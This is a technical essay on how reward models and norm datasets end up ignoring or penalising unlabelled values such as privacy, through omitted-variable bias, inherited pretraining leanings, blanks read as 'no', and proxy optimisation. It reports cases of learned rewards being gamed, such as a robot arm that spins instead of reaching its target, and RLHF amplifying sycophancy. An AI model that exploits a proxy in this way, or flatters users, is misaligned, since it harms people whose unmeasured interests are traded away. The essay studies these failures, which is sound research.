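Let answer A, the letter that mentions the debts and the depression, have h = 1.0 and p = −3, and let answer B, the plainer letter, have h = 0.9 and p = 0. The fitted model scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.8, but their true values are −1.0 and 1.8. The model predicts that people will choose A 55% of the time, whereas people who weighed both values would choose it about 6% of the time.

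The model has accurately learned the answers to the question on the form, so there is no statistical error here. But the developer is using the score to answer a broader question.

Even a small weight on privacy would change the ranking of this pair, since A scores higher than B only while b is below 0.067. If annotators gave privacy a tenth of its proper weight, b would be 0.1 and B would win by 1.8 to 1.7. But this would protect privacy only weakly, because a letter as indiscreet as A with h = 1.1 would score 1.9 and still beat B.

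*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models annotators with limited attention. The log-odds of a choice are η + β·Δ, where Δ is the difference in value that careful deliberation would find, β is the annotator's attention to the comparison, and η is a default, such as a habit of choosing the first answer. When choices split almost evenly, the two answers may be close in value, or the difference may be large but hard to notice. A Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in value. More labels of the same kind don't solve this, because different combinations of value, attention and defaults can produce identical choices. Even if a developer knew β, the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better would grow as 1/β², so a tenth of the attention would require about a hundred times as many labels.

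Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Xing gives an example with three answers worth 2, 1 and 0. Annotators choose the best answer over each of the others 52.5% of the time, but they choose the middle answer over the worst 62% of the time because they find those two easier to tell apart. The majority is right in all three comparisons, yet the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the middle answer first.

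No single set of scores can reproduce that pattern exactly, so a developer can test for it. Xing found more inconsistencies of this kind than chance would produce in votes from the comparison site Chatbot Arena. Uneven attention would explain them, but so might differences in taste among voters. The test would also miss the simplest failure, in which every annotator ignores privacy completely, because the choices would then follow 2h and the scores would fit them without any inconsistency.

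### When disclosure stands in for helpfulness

The estimate of zero depends on the model measuring helpfulness well, which can be hard to do from text. For example, whether a reference persuades a landlord depends partly on the landlord. Disclosures, such as a diagnosis or a sum of money, are easier to detect. If letters with more disclosures also tend to be more helpful, the model can use disclosure as a substitute for the helpfulness it can't detect. Statisticians call the resulting error omitted-variable bias, in which the estimated effect of a variable in the model includes part of the effect of a correlated variable that the model lacks.

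The calculation is simplest if we use the scores behind the choices, because ordinary linear regression then applies. Suppose that

h = −0.5p + noise,

where the noise is unrelated to p. Annotators value each letter at 2h, which equals −p + 2·noise. If the model can see p but not h, the best fit is b = −1. That is an aversion to privacy, which is worse than indifference. Answer A now scores 3 and answer B scores 0.

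Most models will have an imperfect measure of helpfulness, between these extremes. Let κ be the share of that measure's variation that reflects real helpfulness, after allowing for what p predicts. It is 1 for a perfect measure and 0 for pure noise. Regression then gives a = 2κ and b = −(1 − κ), so p accounts for the part of the relationship that the model's measure of h misses. The table shows the two letters' scores if the model happens to measure their helpfulness correctly.

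| κ | a | b | Score of A | Score of B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | −0.25 | 2.25 | 1.35 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

If the data were yes-or-no choices instead of scores, the unexplained noise would also shrink the weights towards zero, but b would still be negative. The size of b depends on a correlation that the developer usually doesn't know and can at best bound.

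Omitted-variable bias can also hide a value that annotators did judge. If they score letters at the full 2h + p and the model is given only p, the fitted weight on p is 1 − 1 = 0, so the model is indifferent to privacy.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is an early systematic study of these errors. The researchers generated preferences from a known reward, trained reward models on them, and then trained simulated robots to maximise the learned scores. In one task, a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon. The robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model could observe everything relevant, but only 4% of the time when the researchers hid information about the food from the model. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon close to the person's mouth but spilled the food. The task was still feasible,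 since a robot with the same limited information succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward.

The learned reward had changed roughly as omitted-variable bias predicts. It gave more weight to part of the distance between spoon and mouth, which does matter, but also to a joint angle and two components of the robot's movements, which have no bearing on the true reward.

Standard accuracy tests can miss such errors. In another task, where a robot arm had to reach a target, the reward model correctly predicted 96.6% of the preferences in a test set. But the robot trained on this model succeeded only 10% of the time, compared with 83% when trained on the true reward. It had learned to fold its arm and spin. In the training data, faster movement was correlated with slightly higher reward, so the learned reward rose with speed. Test data from the same source contain the same correlation,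 so a model that relies on it will do well on them.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, found a similar problem with text. They took truthfulness and instruction-following scores from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and generated new labels from a reward that was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They varied how strongly the two scores were correlated in the training pairs. Then they tested the reward models on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs with a negative correlation.

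| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so the third row is the most realistic. Both values influenced these labels, yet the models failed to separate them with limited data. A value that annotators never judged would be even harder to recover.

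*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes preference models trained on 42,000 comparisons each, in mixtures ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. Models trained only on helpfulness did significantly worse than chance on the harmlessness comparisons. This looks like a weight of the wrong sign on harmlessness.

A reward model that usually scores the more harmful answer higher may give harmlessness a negative weight. It may also give harmlessness zero weight and score those answers higher because they are usually more helpful. Distinguishing the two explanations requires pairs of answers that are equally helpful but differ in harm.

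Researchers have run such controlled tests on simpler features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used pairs altered to isolate one feature at a time, and found that preference models often relied on these features more than people did. The features were also unevenly distributed in a sample of the models' training data, so the models could have learned them as shortcuts.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they had an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). An older model could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers of similar length, but it often scored the padded correct answer above the incorrect one. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise incorrect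 answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Whether a reward model rewards or penalises a feature that annotators were never asked about can thus depend on how its developer selects the data.

All five reward models penalized honesty about uncertainty. Each scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with an expression of doubt. When the correct answer contained such an expression, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

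Fein and colleagues reduced these biases by finding the direction in a model's internal activations that represents the feature and removing it. In the linear model, this amounts to setting the feature's weight to zero. Zero is a sensible weight for length if two answers are equally correct. Doing the same for privacy would replace an aversion with indifference, and the model would still prefer answer A.

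### What a model keeps from pretraining

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model. The reward model therefore has some representation of privacy before it is trained on any preferences, and may already associate privacy with good or bad answers.

In the linear model, if pretraining leaves b at −0.4 and no pair differs in privacy, b is still −0.4 after training. *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (2021) proves that in networks with several linear layers, the part of the first layer's weights outside the directions in the training data also keeps its initial value. Later layers can still change how strongly that part affects the output, though. In an ordinary neural network, privacy and helpfulness also share many parameters, so training on one can change the weight of the other.

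A weight's starting value can persist even if the data contain some information about that weight. Suppose that Δh is 1 or −1 in every pair, but Δp is 1 or −1 in only 4% of pairs and zero in the rest, and that the two are independent. Near the best fit, plain gradient descent then corrects b about 25 times more slowly than a. By the time training has removed 99% of the error in a, it has removed only about 17% of the error in b. Optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight, such as Adam, can narrow this difference, but they can't correct b if p never varies.

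Weight decay may also work differently with a pretrained model. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additions to them. Decay then shrinks the additions. If the labels contain no information about privacy, decay pulls the model back towards whatever leaning on privacy it had after pretraining, rather than towards indifference.

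Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, for inherited biases. They gave each model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary as an answer. They then compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", with the ranks of words associated with communion, such as "love" and "friends".

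Across 27 questions of this kind, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for 27 questions about the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized by the usual statistical standard (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). The underlying language models showed the same differences, even before they were trained to follow instructions.

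These ten models came from different developers and had different training data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They trained a small Llama model and a small Gemma model on the same preference pairs with the same settings. With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed early in training, and stabilised about a third of the way through without closing.

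They then varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, drawn from a second dataset. More pairs reduced the gap, and around 100,000 seemed enough to counter most of the difference between Llama and Gemma. But models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs also showed a large gap. Their training method was designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, and it may have preserved its leanings too.

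These experiments are good evidence that the starting model matters, because the preference data were identical. They don't show that agency and communion were unlabelled, because Christian and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers in each pair differed on these values or whether annotators responded to any difference. The remaining gap may reflect an inherited weight on an unlabelled value. It could also be that the labels contained information about both values, but too little to overcome the starting point in the training available. Using LoRA may also have limited how far the models could move.

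The gap would not have narrowed if the data had contained no information about these values and the models had been linear. Some information must therefore have reached the models, either from labels relevant to agency and communion or through parameters that these values share with others. The test questions may also exaggerate the remaining gap, because their one-word answers are unlike most of the answers people compare in preference datasets.

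Two models can converge on a weight that no annotator would endorse, so a smaller gap doesn't show that either model has the right weight. To find out which explanation is right, researchers could first list the features on which the Skywork answers differ, as Movva and colleagues did for other datasets. They could then add pairs that differ mainly in agency or communion. If a few hundred such pairs closed a gap that 77,000 ordinary pairs had not, the missing variation would be the likely cause.

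## When a blank is read as "no" in norm datasets

A preference dataset has no column for a value that nobody labelled. Norm datasets often have columns for values, but many of the cells are empty. A typical entry describes an action, gives a verdict such as "it's rude", and tags the values that the action involves. Suppose a worker tags "telling a landlord about my former flatmate's depression" with loyalty but not with care, which covers causing pain or suffering. The worker may have considered care and found it irrelevant, or may not have thought of it. If the missing tag were privacy, a third explanation would be that the form never offered it.

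Medical records have the same problem. Hammoudeh (2020) points out that they list the diseases doctors diagnosed but may not list those doctors ruled out. A record that doesn't mention diabetes could belong to someone who tested negative or to someone who was never tested.

### From blank to zero

A model that predicts tags usually gives each tag its own probability, f. The loss for a tag is −log f if the annotator ticked it and −log(1 − f) if the annotator rejected it. A blank is neither, so the developer has to decide how to treat it. *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2021) describes perhaps the most common choice, assuming that every blank is a "no". Leaving blanks out of the loss doesn't work if the data contain only ticks, because a model could then get zero loss by giving every tag a probability of 1.

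To see what the model learns, take a large group of similar actions, x. Suppose that a share q(x) of them really involve care, and that annotators tag care in a share c of those cases and never tag it otherwise. The tag then appears on a share c·q(x) of the group, and the average loss is

−c·q(x)·log f − (1 − c·q(x))·log(1 − f).

This is lowest when f = c·q(x). If c is 0.25, an action that certainly involves care gets a score of 0.25, and an action that involves it with probability 0.8 gets 0.2. No action scores above 0.25, so a program that reports a value only when its score passes 0.5 will never report care. Adding more data of the same kind only brings the scores closer to these low values.

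*Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) proved this relationship for what is now called positive-unlabelled learning, in which some items are known positives and the rest could be positive or negative. Dividing each score by c recovers q(x), and lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.5c gives the same yes-or-no decisions. Ranking needs no correction, because c·q(x) puts the actions in the same order as q(x). A model can therefore be good at finding the actions most likely to involve care, yet classify none of them as involving care at the 0.5 threshold.

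The same reasoning shows how little a blank may mean. If a tag is missing, the probability that the action involves the value anyway is

(1 − c)·q(x) / (1 − c·q(x)).

With c = 0.25 and q(x) = 0.8, this is 0.75, so three quarters of the zeros for such actions are wrong.

### When dividing by c fails

Developers rarely know c, but Elkan and Noto show that it can be estimated by averaging the model's scores on tagged items held out of training. In a simulation with two clusters of points, this gave 0.193 when the true value was 0.2, using only 20 tagged examples. The method assumes that a tagged item's description leaves no doubt that it is a positive, which is reasonable for well-separated clusters but less so for moral values. Suppose that half of all actions involve care with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. If c is 0.25, the model should score the first group 0.8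 × 0.25 = 0.2, but the average score of tagged actions is 0.17. Dividing 0.2 by 0.17 gives the first group an estimated probability of 1.18 instead of 0.8.

The correction also assumes that c is the same for every item, but annotators may well tag blatant violations more often than subtle ones. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* observes that existing methods for uneven tagging either estimate each item's chance of being tagged or make overly restrictive assumptions.

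If c differs between tags, a program can rank them wrongly even when c is constant for each tag. Suppose annotators tag care in a quarter of the cases where it matters and loyalty in four fifths. An action that certainly involves care and has an even chance of involving loyalty scores 0.25 for care and 0.4 for loyalty. A program that reports only the highest-scoring value will then report loyalty, even though care is more likely to be involved.

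If nobody asked about a value, c and every score are zero, so no division can recover q(x). This can happen in part of a merged dataset, when annotators were asked about care for one source but not for another. If the developer stores the second source's blanks as zeros, the model may learn that actions written in that source's style don't involve care. Zeng and Mai avoided this error by storing "None" in such fields.

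The damage may not show up in test scores if the test data have the same blanks. Suppose that 40% of actions involve care and c is 0.25, so 10% of actions carry the tag. A model that never reports care matches the file 90% of the time. A perfect model reports care for all 40%, so it matches the file only 70% of the time. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows that developers can correct several standard performance measures, but only if they know what share of the unlabelled items are really positive.

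### What the zeros cost in practice

Cole and colleagues measured how much worse models perform when a blank is read as "no", using four image collections with complete labels. They randomly kept one true label per image and hid the rest. The table gives the mean average precision of their fully fine-tuned models, which is higher when a model ranks true labels above false ones.

| Collection | All labels | One true label, hidden ones ignored | One true label, hidden ones read as "no" | One true label, hidden ones estimated |
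|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2012 | 89.1 | 87.1 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
| COCO | 75.8 | 70.5 | 64.1 | 69.0 |
| NUS-WIDE | 52.6 | 46.9 | 42.0 | 51.0 |
| CUB | 32.1 | 21.3 | 19.1 | 16.8 |

The models in the second column were trained on one positive label per image and every true negative, though no real annotator would supply all those negatives for what one label costs. The drop from the second column to the third comes from reading hidden labels as "no". On COCO, it accounts for 6.4 of the 11.7 points lost.

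Here c varied with the number of labelled objects in the image. An object kept its label half the time in an image with two labelled objects, but only one time in ten in an image with ten. If c had been constant, the ranking should not have suffered, given unlimited data. In norm datasets, c could easily vary in the same way. If workers tick the one or two values that seem most important, an action that touches on five values gets more wrong zeros than a simple one, so the tags are least complete for the hardest cases.

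The last column shows results for a method that estimates the hidden labels during training. It recovered most of the lost performance on VOC 2012 and NUS-WIDE and about two fifths of it on COCO, but did worse than the simple assumption on CUB, a set of bird photographs with more than 30 true attributes per image. The method also requires the average number of true labels per image, which Cole and colleagues calculated from the complete data.

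Later work has improved on these results. *One Positive Label is Sufficient* (2022) derives an unbiased estimate of the full loss from one positive label per item. In *Pseudo Labels for Single Positive Multi-Label Learning*, Arroyo (2023) trained one network on single labels and a second on the first one's predictions, and the second performed nearly as well as a network trained on complete labels. These results are good reasons not to simply record missing labels as zeros. However, the experiments used datasets whose missing labels could be checked, and norm datasets have no complete version. Cole and colleagues also acknowledge that real annotators probably favour familiar categories and conspicuous objects, whereas their simulation hid labels at random.

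### What the forms ask

The best-known norm datasets date from 2020 to 2023, and researchers still draw on them. For example, *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), which evaluates social reasoning in language models, cites both Social Chemistry and Delphi, a model trained on a collection that includes Social Chemistry.

Social Chemistry comes closest to a checklist of values. Workers read a rule of thumb and were asked which of five moral foundations "best fit" it. They could tick any number of them, including none. A blank for care could therefore mean that care was irrelevant, that the worker overlooked it, or that it fit less well than another foundation. Most rules have only one set of tags, since there are 365,000 sets for 292,000 rules. Forbes and colleagues left out a sixth foundation, liberty and oppression, which psychologists had added later, so a model trained on the dataset will have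 no output for liberty.

For 400 of the rules, Forbes and colleagues collected annotations from 50 workers per rule. Even that many answers wouldn't separate c from q(x). If 10 of the 50 workers tick care, the rule may clearly involve care but only a fifth of people notice, or only a fifth of people may think care is relevant. Asking some workers directly whether the rule involves care, and letting them answer "no" or "not sure", would help to distinguish the two.

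ETHICS has no common set of tags. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, gave each of its five sections its own scenarios and question. In the utilitarianism section, workers ranked pairs of scenarios by how pleasant they were for the person in them. A scenario in which someone enjoys reading a flatmate's diary could rank high, since workers weren't asked about the flatmate. The dataset doesn't record how the other four frameworks would judge the same scenario, although *EALM (2023)* later introduced a version with a column for each of the five.

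The ValuePrism dataset replaces the fixed checklist with an open list. To build it, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, had GPT-4 list the relevant values, rights and duties for 31,000 situations, about seven per situation. They then trained a model, Kaleido, to predict whether a value is relevant to a situation. The positive examples were values GPT-4 had listed for that situation, and the negative examples were values it had listed for other situations. A value labeled "not relevant" is therefore one that GPT-4 didn't list for that situation.

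Kaleido's scores aren't capped at c, because these negatives are only a sample. Suppose GPT-4 lists privacy for a quarter of situations like the flatmate's, and privacy is sampled as a negative for 5% of them. Kaleido then learns a score of about 0.25/(0.25 + 0.05), or 0.83. Doubling the negatives would lower the score to 0.71, even though privacy matters just as much. The score still depends on how often GPT-4 lists privacy, and would be zero if GPT-4 never listed it.

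Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that their training task is closer to predicting GPT-4's lists than human judgement. When they asked 18 people about each of 700 values, rights and duties, the correlation between Kaleido's score and the share of people who found the item relevant was only 0.25 to 0.31. This may understate Kaleido's ability if all 700 came from GPT-4's lists, since most would then be relevant to some degree.

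They also asked crowd workers to add anything GPT-4 had missed, and received suggestions 0.35% of the time. Another of their experiments suggests that the lists were less complete than this low rate implies. A version of Kaleido that produced 11 items per situation beat GPT-4's seven on coverage in 86% of comparisons, though part of the difference may be a general preference for longer lists, which Sorensen and colleagues mention. People seem to recognise a missing item much more easily when they are shown it than when they have to think of it themselves. Human checks of this kind can therefore miss the same items as the list they are checking.

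ValuePrism's vocabulary is broad enough to match 97.5% of the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But a right that appears somewhere in the dataset can still be missing from the annotations for situations where it matters.

### From a missing tag to a verdict

Sorensen and colleagues also show how tags can produce a verdict on an action. They multiply each value's relevance, R, by its valence, V, which is positive if the value supports the action and negative if it opposes it, and add up the results:

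verdict = Σ R · V.

A value with a relevance of zero has no effect, which is the simplest case of learned indifference. Partial tagging can be enough to reverse the verdict. Suppose honesty supports telling the landlord about the depression, with a true relevance of 0.5, and privacy opposes it, with a true relevance of 1. The verdict should be 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Now suppose annotators tag honesty in 80% of the cases where it is relevant and privacy in only 25%. A model that treats blanks as zeros learns relevances of 0.4 for honesty and 0.25 for privacy. The verdict becomes 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, which favors telling the landlord.

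### What "okay" covers

For verdicts, the equivalent of a blank is the neutral label. In Social Chemistry, the middle of the five-point scale is "Expected / OK". Its description is "normal; generally expected by society", and its examples are wearing clothes and showing up to work on time. People more or less have to do these things, yet the label also covers things they are merely free to do. A separate question about cultural pressure has the option "discretionary", for actions under little or no pressure either way. The question about legality defines "legal" as "not illegal".

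For the commonsense morality part of ETHICS, workers wrote pairs of short scenarios. The narrator does something clearly wrong in one scenario and something "not clearly wrong" in the other. The second label covers heroic acts, everyday duties and harmless hobbies. It might also have covered doubtful acts, but Hendrycks and colleagues avoided divisive topics and discarded scenarios on which workers disagreed. They intended the dataset to measure models' ethical knowledge and considered it too small to teach a model ethics soundly.

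The meaning of these labels changed when other researchers reused them. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) combined several datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank, with 1.7 million examples, and used it to train Delphi to judge everyday actions as positive, discretionary or negative. ETHICS has only two labels and no written verdicts, so they wrote a list of phrases for its labels. An ETHICS worker had only needed to judge that "I used the food with permission" was not clearly wrong, but the example was given the verdict "It's good" in the Norm Bank.

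The Norm Bank treats a dataset of online posts similarly. Annotators had marked posts that were offensive or lewd, and the Norm Bank labels these bad and the others good. A polite post that reveals a flatmate's diagnosis would count as good unless an annotator found it offensive.

Delphi's main test scores also merge the upper two classes, positive and discretionary. Delphi chose the right one of the three classes 80.4% of the time, or 93.5% when Jiang and colleagues counted those two as the same answer, so two thirds of its errors were confusions between "good" and "up to you". They argue that the boundary is often unclear, as with eating apples. Merging the classes is fair if the question is whether an action is bad, but the higher figure doesn't show that Delphi can tell approval from a lack of objection.

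A verdict also doesn't record the kind of reason behind it. *A Word on Machine Ethics (2021)* objects that Delphi mixes medical advice and religious rules with morality when it says "It's bad" about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy and "you shouldn't" about drinking coffee as a Mormon. It also questions how anyone could show that the Norm Bank's situations are representative of those that call for moral judgement.

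Social Chemistry is meant to cover the norms of English-speaking North America. Of its 137 annotators, 89% identified as white and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States. The public file doesn't include these details, so *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms? (2025)* used data from the dataset's creators. The ETHICS annotators were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Sorensen and colleagues had 613 people from varied social groups review part of ValuePrism and found no significant differences between groups, but all of them lived in the United States. A value that few people in such a sample would notice will have a low c, even if it is obvious to people elsewhere.

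### Not forbidden, or allowed?

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, distinguishes two kinds of permission that the word "okay" covers. In *Norm and Action* (1963), the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright called an action weakly permitted if no rule forbids it and strongly permitted if a rule allows it. If a tenancy agreement doesn't mention pets, the tenant has weak permission to keep a cat. A clause saying "Tenants may keep one cat" would give strong permission. The legal theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin examined the maxim that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. It is true by definition for weak permission, but true for strong permission only if the rules leave no gaps.

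A model's "it's okay" could be either kind of permission. Social Chemistry contains many strong permissions, where a worker writes a rule that allows something, such as "It's okay to ask someone not to smoke in your car". "Legal", defined as "not illegal", is a weak permission, and so is "not clearly wrong" in ETHICS. The Norm Bank converts "not clearly wrong" to "It's good", which goes beyond even strong permission.

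The charge that Delphi presents weak permission as strong is therefore only partly right. Social Chemistry supplies 83% of the Norm Bank's examples of judged actions, while ETHICS and the online posts together supply about 4%, and not all of those have positive labels. Most of Delphi's training data for "okay" came from people who had written a verdict. The larger problem is that Delphi must output one of three classes, none of which means "no known rule". A user who asks about disclosing the flatmate's depression and gets the answer "It's okay" can't tell whether annotators approved of such disclosures or never considered them.

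Treating silence as permission has a good defence. Most of what people do in a day falls under no explicit rule, and an assistant that needed a rule before approving of reading in bed would be useless. Many legal systems also leave private citizens free to do what the law doesn't prohibit.

This default is more sensible when annotators are more likely to object to a wrong action. Suppose that 20% of actions of some kind are wrong. If annotators notice the problem 90% of the time, the formula for blanks gives an action without an objection only a 2.4% chance of being wrong. If they notice it 25% of the time, the chance is still 16%, only slightly below the original 20%. In the first case, permitting the action is the better choice unless the harm of a wrong action is more than about 40 times the benefit of a harmless one. In the second, that threshold falls to a little over five times the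 benefit.

The default is clearly right for reading in bed, since almost anyone would notice a serious objection and little is at stake. It is much weaker for the flatmate's diagnosis, because the person with most reason to object is absent, the form doesn't mention privacy, and the disclosure can't be undone. A system could at least report "Nobody in the data objected to this", which is less reassuring than "It's okay" but is the answer the labels support.

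## What optimisation does to a value with no weight

If a reward model puts no weight on privacy, it neither rewards nor penalises disclosure in itself. The harm begins when disclosing private information makes the flatmate's reference more helpful, because training can then raise the score by teaching the language model to disclose it. With no weight on privacy, even a tiny gain in helpfulness outweighs any loss of privacy.

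### Attributes that share a budget

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this exchange with a person who relies on a robot to change the world. They describe the world by L numbers, called attributes, and assume that the person is better off whenever any of them rises. Each attribute has a minimum. Resources are limited, so the possible states s are those with C(s) ≤ 0. The function C increases with every attribute, so each attribute uses up part of a shared budget. The robot maximises a proxy that increases with some of the attributes and ignores at least one.

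According to their Theorem 1, if the robot's changes converge to a final state, every attribute that the proxy ignores is at its minimum there. To prove this, suppose that the proxy ignores privacy, and that privacy is still above its minimum in the final state. The robot could lower privacy slightly and spend the freed part of the budget on an attribute in the proxy. The new state would be possible and would have a higher proxy value, so the supposed final state was not the best one the robot could reach.

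The person's true utility doesn't appear in this proof, so the result holds however much the person cares about privacy. But the proof does require that privacy use some of the shared budget. Otherwise, lowering privacy would free none of the budget, and the proxy would not increase.

A minimum can be tolerable, so Theorem 1 alone doesn't imply a bad outcome. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which optimisation eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level. For every such level, the possible states that are at least as good must form a bounded set, so that pushing any attribute far enough makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. At least one ignored attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the boundedness condition is also necessary. Without it, the robot could maximise some incomplete proxy while true utility kept returning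 to an acceptable level.

A small example shows why both conditions matter. In it, h and p are the changes in helpfulness and privacy from their present levels, the budget is h + p ≤ 0, and true utility is 2 − e^−h − e^−p, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the last. Utility starts at 0. A robot that maximises h alone drives p to its minimum. If that minimum is −1, utility ends at −1.1. If it is −3, utility ends at −18.1, and if p has no minimum, utility falls without limit. But if true utility were h + p, each unit of helpfulness gained would offset the unit of privacy lost, and utility would stay at 0 however far p fell.

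*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) traces the underlying idea to a 1991 paper by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift their effort towards the tasks their employer can measure because their interests differ from the employer's. Theorem 1 requires only a maximiser and a shared budget, not a conflict of interest.

### A proxy that helps at first

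Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a recommender system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy because the other two are harder to measure.

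For example, suppose no attribute can be negative and the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being. The table shows the attribute values as the system moves its budget evenly from the ignored pair to the proxy pair.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
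| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The incomplete proxy works well for the first half of the optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point with sensitivity, which is roughly the true utility gained per unit of budget spent on an attribute. Here it is 1/(2s) for an attribute at level s. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for well-being, so moving budget from well-being to revenue raises true utility. At (5, 5, 5, 5) it is 0.1 for all four attributes. After that, the system moves budget away from attributes where it would add more true utility.

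The proxy doesn't show the change, because it rises throughout. The last step is especially wasteful, raising the proxy by 1% while lowering true utility by 12%. Someone who tested the system early would have correctly concluded that optimisation was improving it.

The attributes can't fall below zero, so the total damage is modest, and from some starting points there is none. From (1, 1, 9.9, 0), where true utility is 11.9, even the proxy's optimum would be an improvement. The path in the table also assumes that the system wastes nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that a wasteful robot could destroy an ignored attribute for a negligible gain in the proxy, in which case the only safe choice is to switch the robot off immediately. They also consider a robot that holds the ignored attributes constant. In this example that would be safe but useless, because with diversity and well-being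 both fixed at 7, the remaining budget doesn't allow the other two attributes to sum to more than 1 + 1.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about agents that pursue a fixed objective defined over outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, random behaviour is harmless and a highly capable agent causes a catastrophe, but an agent with the right limit on its capability avoids catastrophe and produces something valuable. The third row of the table shows the right limit. Finding that row requires some knowledge of the attributes that the proxy leaves out, which the designers lacked.

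### Staying close to a starting model

Developers maximise a language model's score subject to the Kullback-Leibler penalty, so the effect on privacy also depends on the kinds of letters the starting model writes.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the exact solution to this problem. The best policy takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(λ · score), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number λ is large when the penalty is weak. They prove that training then changes the average of any feature of the answers by

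Cov(feature, exp(λ · score)) / E[exp(λ · score)],

where the covariance and the average E are both taken over the starting model's answers. A feature with no weight in the score can therefore still change, if it tends to occur together with high scores.

Suppose that the score is h alone. In the starting model's letters, let h and p each follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), with correlation ρ. We can then write

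p = ρh + √(1 − ρ²) · z,

where z is also standard normal and independent of h. Multiplying the bell curve for h, which is proportional to e^(−h²/2), by e^(λh) gives a bell curve of the same width centred on λ. Nothing happens to z. The mean of h therefore rises by λ, and the mean of p changes by ρλ.

If ρ is 0, privacy does not change, however strong the training. If ρ is −0.4 and λ is 3, privacy falls by 1.2 standard deviations. If 5% of the starting model's letters contain a serious breach, meaning that p is below −1.64, about 33% do after this training. Breaches became more common because the starting model's more persuasive letters also tended to be less discreet, even though no annotator preferred these disclosures and the reward model does not reward them.

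A λ of 3 is strong optimisation, since it makes the average letter as helpful as the best one in about 740 from the starting model. But gentler methods have the same side effect. If a developer skips the training, has the starting model write 16 letters and picks the most helpful, h rises by 1.77 on average and p falls by 0.71.

In this calculation, strengthening the penalty lowers λ, which shrinks the gain in helpfulness and the loss of privacy in the same proportion, so 0.4 units of privacy are still lost for each unit of helpfulness gained. This ratio depends on how often the starting model writes each kind of letter, whereas the tradeoff in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model comes from a limit on what is possible. A letter could well be both persuasive and discreet, but if the starting model seldom writes one, training under a strong penalty won't make such letters common.

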